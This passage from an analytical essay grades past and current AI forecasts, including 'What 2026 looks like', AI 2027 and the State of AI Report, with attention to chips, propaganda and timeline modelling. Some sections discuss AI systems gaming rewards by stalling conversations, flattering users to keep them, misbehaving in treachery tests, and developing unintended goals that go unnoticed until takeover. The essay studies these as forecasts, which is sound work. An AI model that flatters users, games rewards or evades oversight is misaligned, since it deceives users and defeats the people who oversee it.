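| Public use and economic effect | No detectable effect on GDP in 2024 | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | Right direction, too low |
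| Information and politics | Conservatives get platforms of their own, though AI had little to do with it | The internet splits into ideological territories | Least reliable |
| Government action | The US and China fight over chips | Export controls arrive in 2024 | Right on the rivalry, poor on timing |
| Behaviour of misaligned models | Contrived tests give confusing results in 2025 | Chatbots settle on a story about their pain and an unjust system | Good so far, on few and fairly easy claims |

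Several of these verdicts rest on only a few claims. The 2021 misses are the most useful to examine because Kokotajlo and others have tried to explain them.

### Chip factories

In the 2021 story, the chip shortage starts to ease in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories), even though demand hasn't fallen. AI has also begun to help with chip design, making it easier for newcomers to enter the business, though in the story this effect is small.

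In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer found seven factories that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. In *Asterisk*, Collier said that nearly all the planned factories were late and that she didn't think any had been in production in 2024. Either way, the chip shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Collier also thought Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI would help design chips. He agreed that he had been too optimistic about the factories.

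In the story, a new shortage begins in 2026, just when manufacturers thought they had caught up. This is half right, because there is a shortage in 2026, but it is a continuation of the old one.

Collier suspects that bullish forecasters underestimate physical delays. Kokotajlo used to agree but now thinks the idea is a myth. His evidence was that the public had taken up chatbots faster than he predicted, but Collier pointed out that she hadn't asked about that. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives her suspicion some support, because experts there forecast 60 times as much carbon capture from the air as facilities achieved in 2024.

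The current scenarios have done better on construction, mainly because the construction they predict is of data centres. In February, the AI Futures Project graded compute growth as mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* calls investment Aschenbrenner's most clearly vindicated claim. With enough money, data centres can probably be built fairly quickly, while a new chip factory takes years whatever the budget. If so, a scenario that needs more data centres is more reliable than one that needs new factories, at least until the data centres need more chips than the existing factories can make.

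### Use and economic effect

Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use AI. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but more than a billion people now use AI.

*What 2026 looks like* was also too cautious about money. It predicted in a note that the global chatbot market, which an article had put at around $2 billion a year, would grow faster than 30% a year. At 30%, the market would have reached about $5.7 billion in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year. Not all of that came from chatbots, but the gap is too big for that to matter much. The prediction was correct, but the minimum it set was far below the actual growth.

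He also wrote that AI would have no detectable effect on GDP in 2024 and would not have accelerated world growth by 2026, just as the internet hadn't. He now cites this as evidence that he wasn't overexcited. That is fair, but these forecasts are a weak test of his foresight, because the easiest prediction about GDP growth in any year is that it will be normal.

Kokotajlo's mistake about video games shows how a claim about AI's abilities can prove more accurate than a claim about products. He expected assistants that would play games with their users. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Anthropic's Fable model beat Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. AI could therefore play at least some games in the year he gave, but no company made this a main attraction.

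Like Kokotajlo, the forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected too little revenue and too much political reaction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that about half of the survey was on benchmarks and half on real-world effects. On the five benchmarks with published medians, forecasts were off by an average of about 11% of the true score. Revenue forecasts were too low by nearly half, and forecasts of the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's top problem were too high by a factor of three. The benchmark and revenue errors aren't strictly comparable, because benchmark scores stop at 100% and revenue has no ceiling.

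### Export controls

The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about two years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story.

Other forecasts expected events too early. The State of AI Report (2026) reviews its own 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but three years later chips were at the centre of US export policy. Both forecasts identified the right conflict, but one was years too early and the other years too late. Rivalry was visibly growing in 2018, but the date depended on when one government decided to act, and nobody can extrapolate that from a trend.

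Kokotajlo's other dates err in both directions. He predicted the Diplomacy milestone three years too late, reasoning models slightly too late, and agents and assistants at about the right time. He predicted the end of the chip shortage at least two years too early. So he mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress and overestimated the speed of the world's physical and political response to it, and applying one multiplier to all his dates would make some of them worse.

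Readers can't assume that bold scenarios always err in the same direction on capabilities. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on coding benchmarks in 2025 than occurred, but by November 2026 its authors thought AI research had sped up more than the scenario predicted.

### Propaganda

In the scenario, Russia and others start using language models in 2024 to produce far more propaganda at low cost. Political campaigns train models on polling data to find content that shifts opinion, and newsfeeds and chatbots nudge people towards approved views. By 2026 the internet is divided into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and most people stay in one and adopt its opinions. The Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet, with its own email, social network and payments, but its propaganda models are years behind.

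None of those territories exists as described, at least in the West. Elon Musk bought Twitter and turned it into X, which could have started a split, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo counts that against himself, and says he would have claimed success if people had divided more sharply between X and its left-leaning rival Bluesky. Smaller political platforms such as Gab and Truth Social exist, but he said they didn't need a push from AI.

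Kokotajlo and Collier explained the failed prediction differently. Kokotajlo usually says that governments, companies and political campaigns have been slower than he feared to misuse the technology, but he told Collier he was no longer sure of that. He also thought that technology companies, which were supposed to build the system, no longer wanted to steer political debate.

Collier suspects that the technology is worse at this job than people expected. Her impression from the research on persuasion is that people rarely change their core political beliefs. She also thinks it is hard to give a model a partisan slant, and that xAI has had only limited success doing so with Grok. A Chinese developer told her that the party line in Chinese models is a crude layer over much the same training data that other models use.

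If Kokotajlo is right, the danger remains and will appear when somebody powerful tries hard enough, but if Collier is right, such attempts will mostly fail. Kokotajlo thinks Grok is a poor test case, because a chatbot that starts talking about "white genocide" only puts people off, while a competent propagandist would train in a very slight tilt that no single answer would reveal. He accepts that this would be technically difficult, since the company would have to measure whether each user's views had moved and then train on that measurement. Collier thinks that is very hard to do quickly enough to be useful.

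Kokotajlo agrees that he was probably wrong overall about AI propaganda, but he hasn't ruled out having been right. He thinks its effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, or it could be negligible. Bot farm operators don't publish papers, and the platforms keep their data private. He admitted that he still uses Reddit to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows bots could easily mislead him. He was already uncertain after ChatGPT came out, when he wrote that he had become a bit less worried about propaganda, wasn't sure why, and might just be in a better mood.

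That doubt applies to only part of the prediction. Hidden persuasion might be widespread without anyone having measured it, but an internet divided into separate territories, each with its own email and social networks, would be visible to everybody, so that part of the prediction is wrong either way. One reader of the interview defended the prediction on the grounds that flattering chatbots and recommendation systems now shape opinion in less visible ways, but by that standard almost any influence of software on people would confirm it.

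Another faulty premise, that strong AI would stay scarce, appeared in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario and again in Aschenbrenner's current one. Kokotajlo thought small groups couldn't afford good propaganda models, and Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade. Free Chinese models now make that premise look wrong.

When Newman brought up the propaganda miss in a discussion of *AI 2027* on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo objected that *AI 2027* doesn't describe AI propaganda happening by mid-2026. He was right, and the miss shouldn't lower *AI 2027*'s grade. But because the scenario doesn't make that prediction, its authors haven't yet shown that they have got better at this kind of claim.

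### Misaligned models

In the 2021 story, when the AIs of 2024 pursue the wrong goal, they do so blatantly. One is rewarded for long conversations, so it stalls, and the company adjusts the reward. Something like this problem did appear, but the real failures were harder to spot. Kokotajlo says someone at OpenAI told him that, in their opinion, product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and get them to upgrade. He describes the flattery that users complained about as a general pattern across conversations, with no particular sentence to point to.

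*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent tracker, reports that the dangers in *AI 2027* are arriving early while most of the scenario's claims about capabilities are late. It concludes that the risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. However, it marked only 4 of its 53 predictions as behind, so "most" must either refer to very few claims or include some with a milder mark. The best-known early arrival, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws, was also a capability, and it came as a side effect of training on code and reasoning. Classifying it as a capability instead of a risk would make risks look less early and capabilities less late.

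None of these claims tests whether much stronger AIs successfully deceive people, which decides how *AI 2027* ends. Predicting that researchers will find strange behaviour in contrived tests is much easier.

### Do technical claims beat social ones?

After skimming his own grades, Spicer thought that specific technical claims seemed to have done better than claims about broader effects on society. He published totals by year, not by kind of claim, so we can't use them to check this directly. But he named his three best and two worst claims, and Kokotajlo later gave verdicts on eight others, which gives us 13 claims to sort by kind.

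Six of the thirteen claims are about AI models and what they do: no substantially bigger models in 2024, the size of the largest training run, the arrival of agents, assistants doing paid work, tests for treachery giving confusing results, and chatbots' accounts of their feelings. Spicer or Kokotajlo judged the first five right and the last partly right. The other seven concern revenue, the fading hype, the chip shortage, an AI-written forum post, assistants playing games, the number of users and the split internet. Only the revenue claim was fully right.

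Five of the six technical claims were correct, compared with one of the other seven. If the six correct claims had fallen at random among the 13, at least five would be technical only about one time in 40. But judging just one claim differently raises that chance to about one in 12. This happens if companies did train bigger models in 2024, as Collier and Kokotajlo thought, or if paid work by assistants counts as an economic claim.

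The sample is also biased. Spicer picked his five claims because they were his best and worst, and Collier chose many of the others because they would make good conversation. Extreme examples exaggerate any difference. Spicer's impression is probably right about the 2021 story, but these 13 claims can't show how large the difference is.

### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report has a larger sample, with fixed deadlines. The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives each of its 69 graded forecasts a topic, a verdict and a reason. The published breakdown by topic stops with the forecasts made in 2024. Adding the ten from 2025 gives these totals, with half credit for partial hits:

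| Topic | Forecasts | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Biology, tools and talent | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

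The State of AI Report's research forecasts scored 64%, and all its other forecasts together scored 55%. A gap that size, in either direction, would turn up by chance nearly half the time. Lenient grading may also have inflated it. One research forecast said that a small image model would match the best one's accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. It was graded a hit because of a model that had about a fifth of the parameters and was slightly less accurate. Another said that game-playing AIs of a certain design would surpass humans, and was graded a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction". If those two are regraded as partial hits, research falls to 58% and the gap almost disappears. The report's record therefore gives little support to the idea that technical claims are generally more reliable.

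The eight hardware forecasts concern takeovers, market values, investments and trade, not how much compute companies would use, so their poor score isn't a good reason to distrust claims about compute. The failed forecasts include a wave of takeovers among chip start-ups and a $500 billion market value for ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Together with the investment score, these failures suggest that individual deals are hard to forecast even when the flow of money into AI isn't.

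The State of AI Report says its misses have more to do with timing than direction. It gives two good examples, the trade war over chips and a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training one model. A third would be its 2021 forecast that Anthropic would become a leading centre of AGI research within the year. But several of the 23 misses never came true, including the predicted takeovers.

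The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* says that it is much harder to forecast who will make something happen than what will happen. In 2024 the report predicted that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the trend towards personal AI that runs on a phone or laptop. The trend arrived, but small open models and rival assistants drove it, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Google's Gemini model.

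The scorecard partly supports this. Ten of the 69 forecasts have a named company achieving something. Three were hits, two were partial and five were misses. They scored 40%, against 60% for the rest. All three hits were about DeepMind, so DeepMind may have been a safe bet.

Kokotajlo also misjudged which actors would matter. His list of companies with giant models in 2022 leaves out Anthropic. In his scenario, the Mormons build a conservative alternative to the big platforms, but Musk was the one who changed the political map. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by inventing a company, OpenBrain, although its story still depends on one company having a clear lead.

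The 2025 forecasts also show how often predictions that link two outcomes come only partly true. Five of the ten were partial hits, and in four of those only one of the two outcomes had clearly happened by the time of grading. AI risks reached the UN Security Council, but no cyberattack had triggered the debate. Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but the Supreme Court had not struck it down. Opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but its effect on the November elections was still unknown, as the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains. An AI-made short film caused a backlash, but broad acclaim was harder to establish.

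Scenarios consist mostly of causal links between developments, and they call for caution because those links can be wrong even when the developments occur. AI agents arrived without the games that Kokotajlo expected to produce them, and conservative platforms arrived without the AI he had linked to them.

### Why some kinds of claim do better

One explanation is that some quantities follow measurable trends. By 2021, training compute had grown steadily for years, while propaganda had no comparable trend. That fits the overall pattern, but measurable quantities aren't always easy to forecast. Forecasters badly underestimated chatbot users and company revenue, although both are easy to count. A trend seems to show the direction and rough size of a change, but it doesn't help much when growth suddenly speeds up.

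The number of actors also matters. Suppose five companies each have an independent 30% chance of releasing a useful agent this year. The chance that at least one does is 83%, though each company's own chance is still 30%. This would explain why "someone will build agents" proved right and "Apple will lead" proved wrong. But an outcome that needs many people to act together becomes less likely as their number grows. The split internet needed platforms, governments and ordinary users to sort themselves into the same few groups.

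The third possibility is wording, since predictions that something will grow or become controversial are easier to pass than predictions with a number in them. In the State of AI Report, the 21 of 69 forecasts that include a numerical threshold scored 52%, against 59% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to mean much with so few forecasts. "Situational Awareness" is a better example. Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do?* (2026) found that AI had met the benchmarks Aschenbrenner expected but that the progress hadn't felt like the shocking leap he described, so a grader could pass or fail him depending on which version of the claim they chose.

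Forecasts that nothing will change are easier to get right. Five of the State of AI Report's forecasts were roughly of this kind, such as that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Four were correct and one was partly correct. Kokotajlo's claims about GDP belong in the same group. Readers should ignore most such successes when judging whether a forecaster can foresee change.

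The AI Digest survey is the most useful evidence for distinguishing these explanations, because the same people made numerical forecasts of both benchmarks and real-world quantities. They did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks, and vague wording can't explain that difference. But the comparison includes only two real-world quantities, and the forecasts for one of them started from an outdated figure.

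This evidence can't show whether reliability depended on the kind of claim or on the forecaster's expertise. Kokotajlo knew much more about language models than about chip manufacturing or political movements, so his political forecasts could have been less accurate even if politics were no harder to predict than AI. Separating the two explanations would require equally specific forecasts made by a political scientist in 2021.

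The difficulty of each claim is also uncertain. Before the State of AI Report's ten 2025 forecasts came due, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) gave an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that about 3.1 would come true. The score was 2 counting only full hits and 4.5 with half credit for partial ones, so the forecasts did worse or better than expected depending on the scoring rule. Without similar estimates for the other years, nobody can tell whether the report's geopolitical forecasts are worse than its others or just harder to get right.

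Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, according to the two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essays, so any scorecard favours numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more. Of the eight claims in the Aschenbrenner scorecard, the three on track concern benchmarks, compute and investment, and the one marked wrong concerns who would control the technology. The four without a verdict include the intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage that is supposed to follow from it.

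## Whether the record extends to AI that speeds up its own development

None of the dates that graded scenarios give for an intelligence explosion or for people losing control of AI have arrived yet, so nobody has been able to grade those claims. They are the claims that make *AI 2027* alarming. The scorecards so far cover earlier years, when humans did most of the AI research.

### Why AI research automation is a different test

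In 2021 Kokotajlo could assume that the speed of AI progress didn't depend on the AI in his scenario. He extended the trends of rising company spending, cheaper chips and better training methods, and a small error in the speed moved his dates only slightly. Once AI does the research, the speed depends on how good the AI already is, and an error in estimating that effect compounds.

Suppose the next doubling of AI's abilities takes a year. If the better AI then speeds up research so much that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 4.5 years, and no number of doublings takes more than five. If each doubling instead takes 5% longer, because good ideas are running out and the AI's help doesn't make up for it, ten doublings take 12.6 years and there is no explosion. The two cases are identical for the first year and only three months apart after two doublings,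 so a forecaster could describe the first couple of years accurately without knowing which case it was.

One sceptic who discussed *AI 2027* online found nearly everything in it plausible up to the end of 2026. This reader began to doubt the scenario only at Agent-2, the fictional model of early 2027, which is almost as good as the top human experts at running experiments and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. A correct prediction about 2025 or 2026 gives someone with that view no reason to change their mind.

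*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, describes three positions on what happens once AI reaches human level. Some people expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then a lot, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop that squeezes years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders notice. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, so a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far surpasses people.

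The first substantial evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. The 2021 story never covered this kind of speed-up, and *AI 2027* has done well on it so far. But all three positions allow for a doubling. Aschenbrenner's version needs a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which is at least a tenfold speed-up. The positions differ on whether the pace will keep rising as AI improves, and we can't tell that from a single estimate.

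### The year Kokotajlo didn't publish

In Kokotajlo's unfinished draft of 2027, AI took over, but the draft had little about the intelligence explosion. He expected the story to reach a "singularity" in about 2028 or 2029. He later explained that he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to publish the earlier years first. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him a year after he published them, which limited what he could say in public, and the promised sequel never came out.

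The same trends produced the early years and the takeover in Kokotajlo's story, so he thinks readers who find the early years about right should worry about what comes next. He asked them to name any ability AI would need to speed up AI research, or to take over, that the story didn't already show in a weak but growing form.

The question is a good one, because most of the obvious candidates (writing code, working unsupervised, persuading people) are in the story. But it assumes weak abilities grow into strong ones at about the speed he had in mind, and his correct predictions up to 2026 don't test that assumption. In 2021 he badly misjudged the pace of algorithmic progress and still got most of the early years right.

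Kokotajlo's unpublished draft can also count against him. People who praise the 2021 story for matching events usually consider only the published part. If 2027 passes without an AI takeover, the full story will have been wrong about its most important event. The miss would be mild, since his median date for AGI was around 2029 when he wrote the draft, later than the story's timeline.

Kokotajlo himself considers *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two scenarios, because it has to cross more unknowns.

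### titotal's critique of the timeline model

*AI 2027* couldn't point to a record on AI research automation, so it presented models. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the code for the timeline model and concluded that the model was bad. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

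The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough. The model gave 45% of its weight to a "superexponential" curve, which grows faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. It then sped up progress further to allow for AI helping with research.

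Leaving that last step out, n doublings take this many months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9)

The total never passes 45 months, however large n gets. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite about 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. titotal mainly objected that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, or on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. A curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity.

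The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI is. If the doubling time has to be 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the climb from 15 nanoseconds takes about 160 years. That answers the nanosecond example. It doesn't help with the other half of the problem, which is that the date depends heavily on the 10%, a number the authors chose without much evidence:

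| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to an infinite horizon | Date, counting from April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90 | October 2032 |
| 8% | 56 | December 2029 |
| 10% | 45 | January 2029 |
| 15% | 30 | October 2027 |

The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Its replacement uses a median of 8%, which moves the date back by 11 months.

titotal's second complaint was about fit. Run backwards, the model should roughly reproduce the past, and it didn't. The code assumed that AI's boost to research speed grew by a steady percentage, from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Followed back to 2022, the boost falls to about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. It also implies that research had sped up by more than 60% since then, while Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, put the gain from AI at 3 to 30%. The authors agreed that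 this was a bug. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the plain exponential fits worse. They admitted that the good fit was luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

The third complaint is the hardest to excuse. *AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons curving steeply upwards, and Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of it when new models came out, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. But the forecasting model had not produced the curve. The caption gave the shrinkage as 15%, and the graph left out the two oldest models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. After plotting real runs of the simulation next to the curve, Lifland agreed that it didn't represent them, and the authors apologised.

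They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, then corrected themselves. Fixing the bug made the median about 9 months later. Lifland's median on the simpler model went from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson. His probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

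### Should the curve bend upwards?

On the superexponential curve itself, the AI Futures Project gave no ground. The authors now think they should have given it more than 45%.

Their main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which compares AI with people. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the curve has to rise faster than an exponential at some point, because an exponential never reaches infinity. titotal thought an infinite horizon made no sense, since a person with unlimited time could do almost anything. They replied to titotal that the AI only has to do what a person could do in a given time, at least as quickly, and doesn't have to solve endlessly hard problems.

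They also argue that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, splitting up a job and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project has learned most of what it needs for a two-year one. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends more on scattered bits of knowledge.

Both arguments are fairly convincing about where the curve ends up, but neither shows when it starts to bend. To estimate this, Lifland wrote down how hard various jumps felt to him, then worked out what his answers implied. Each doubling came out about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. No single percentage fits both ranges, and he doesn't regard his intuition as strong evidence.

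titotal made the same point with data. A superexponential curve and a milder three-parameter curve fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that would justify it, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. The authors liked this part, and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

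### What 2026 did to the two sides

METR's measurements since then allow a rough check. The table starts every curve at 15 minutes in April 2025 and ignores any extra boost from AI research automation:

| Assumption about the 80% time horizon | May 2026 | December 2026 | April 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 7 months (METR's original trend) | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours | 5.4 hours | 64 hours |
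| Starts at 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 hours | 12 hours | 9,900 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 256 hours |

The best result METR had published by May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was not the temporary bump titotal had thought it might be. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute, but growth had not slowed by November.

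The authors were closer than their critic on speed. They published their curve in advance, while the 3.6 months in the last row was worked out from the results afterward. But the evidence doesn't show which shape is right. The last two rows agree to within a quarter of an hour this month, but sixteen months from now they differ by a factor of almost 40, with one giving AI that can do five years of a person's work and the other about six weeks.

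Evidence from the year has also supported titotal's doubts about the measure. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked answers than on METR's set. Its author had expected them to be about 4 times longer. Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, either. In the original model, Jurkovic required 1.5 months and Lifland 10 years. Even if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, growing from the first figure to the second would take almost two years. By August the AI Futures Project described the weaknesses of the time-horizon method as "huge", and it now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

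The team's replacement model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one, and the post attributes much of the change to smaller speed-ups before that point. METR's estimate suggests that those speed-ups are larger than the new model allowed. After it came out, Lifland and colleagues went back to expecting the decisive milestone in 2027, so the date from the new model now looks worse than the date from the old one, even though the new model was better.

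This doesn't show that the original model was sound. Lifland has said that the model got perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario and that almost none of the draft reviewers looked at it. Kokotajlo has said that the team first set AGI in 2027 because of his own median, before the later modelling. If 2027 turns out to be right, the credit belongs to his judgement. That would be some reason to trust him, but readers can't inspect his judgement the way titotal inspected the code.

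### The conjunction rule

A scenario's ending also depends on many events all happening, and a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them (the conjunction rule). If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10). Kokotajlo told Asterisk that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims.

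Added detail can make a scenario seem more likely to readers, even though it cannot make the scenario more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

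A second experiment is closer to AI scenarios. In 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

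Philip Tetlock reports a similar problem with scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had specialists work through detailed alternative futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and for Japan, and then asked them for probabilities. They gave so much probability to each that the totals for mutually exclusive outcomes came to well over 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate. The open-minded specialists, whom he called foxes, were more affected than those with one big idea, although foxes were usually the better forecasters.

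That result counts against Kokotajlo's argument that writing out every step can rescue a possibility he had wrongly dismissed. Tetlock's foxes did much the same and became less accurate. But neither study tested people who write a scenario over many months, show it to critics and throw out the first version, as the *AI 2027* team did. That process might remove some of the bias, but nobody has measured whether it does.

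### Linked steps and other routes

The 11% is too pessimistic for most scenarios because the steps aren't independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the ten steps has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten happening rises to about 31%. But Kokotajlo's supporters also have to accept that the more closely a scenario's steps depend on each other, the less its early hits count as separate successes.

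A better reply is that a scenario's ending can come true even if some of its steps don't. Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as both their best guess and one of many possible futures, and the two descriptions are compatible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, which has a 0.6% chance. But the chance of getting more heads than tails is 63%. Someone who predicted ten heads and got seven would have the sequence wrong but would still be right about the outcome that mattered, a majority of heads.

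In the same way, the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* could still happen if China never steals a model in early 2027. The race ending needs roughly four things: AI takes over most AI research, this makes progress much faster, the resulting systems have goals their makers didn't intend, and nobody notices and stops them in time. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41%. At 50% each, it is 6%. Most of the serious disagreement about *AI 2027* is about those four probabilities, and grading the story's details helps very little in estimating the last two.

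### Calibration without results

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI happens once and hasn't happened yet, so no one has a track record of forecasting it. Earlier forecasts also give little reason for confidence. An analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

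The RAND review also warns that calibration may not transfer between kinds of questions. Someone can be good at guessing whether an AI will score above 90% on a given test by next year but bad at guessing when AI will match people at everything, because the second question is vaguer and further off. AI researchers know the subject but often lack forecasting skill, while superforecasters often lack knowledge of the subject, and there is no evidence on whether knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI. Kokotajlo has some of both, so he is an unusually good candidate for trust, but the 2021 story can't show that his skill carries over to vaguer, more distant questions.

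The reviewers rated the robustness of trends in compute and investment "high", along with that of the general shift towards earlier AGI dates. They rated the continuation of scaling laws "medium". Specific timeline predictions got "low" because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain inputs. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, and the reviewers say they don't measure predictive accuracy. Although AI models wrote most of the first draft, the conclusions are sensible and the arguments are easy to check. People directed, checked and revised the draft, and those thanked for comments include Kokotajlo, Cotra and Narayanan.

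The "high" rating for earlier dates seems too high. The reviewers note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. This happened in November, when, according to Mowshowitz, many people rethought their dates because of the same METR report. One prominent forecast that followed came from Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The fact that several well-informed people moved the same way in a fortnight is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were mostly reacting to one document, much of which is secret.

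### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 2021 hardly anyone outside a small circle read Kokotajlo's story, so it had little chance of changing events. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in an interview that he had read it. Kokotajlo's advantage over other forecasters may also have been larger in 2021, since few people were watching language models closely.

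Kokotajlo and colleagues have also advocated policies. They wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy, but they have since published *AI 2040: Plan A* and a proposal for regulating American AI companies. Early dates make both more urgent, though there is little sign that this sways them, since they moved their dates later in 2025 even though that was embarrassing. Many readers took *AI 2027* as advice from the start, and some took it mainly as a warning about competition with China, a reading its authors did not intend.

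Forecasters call it reflexivity when a prediction affects the thing it predicts. The RAND review uses Moore's law as its example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry then planned around the trend, which is partly why the forecast was accurate. Moore said that it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace.

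Publishing a scenario about AI could make it more or less accurate. If executives and officials come to believe that superintelligence is two years away, they may spend more and cut corners to get there first, which would make the scenario more accurate. If they are frightened enough to slow down, the scenario becomes less accurate and looks like a failed prediction, even though it worked as a warning.

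The 2027 claims are harder to grade than anything in the 2021 story because the forecasters' current dates depend on there being no deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, but suppose a company delays a model for six months in 2027 over safety concerns, and no intelligence explosion happens that year. The forecasters could say that the condition failed, and a critic could say that six months made no difference. To settle the dispute, the forecasters would have to say beforehand how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count as a slowdown.
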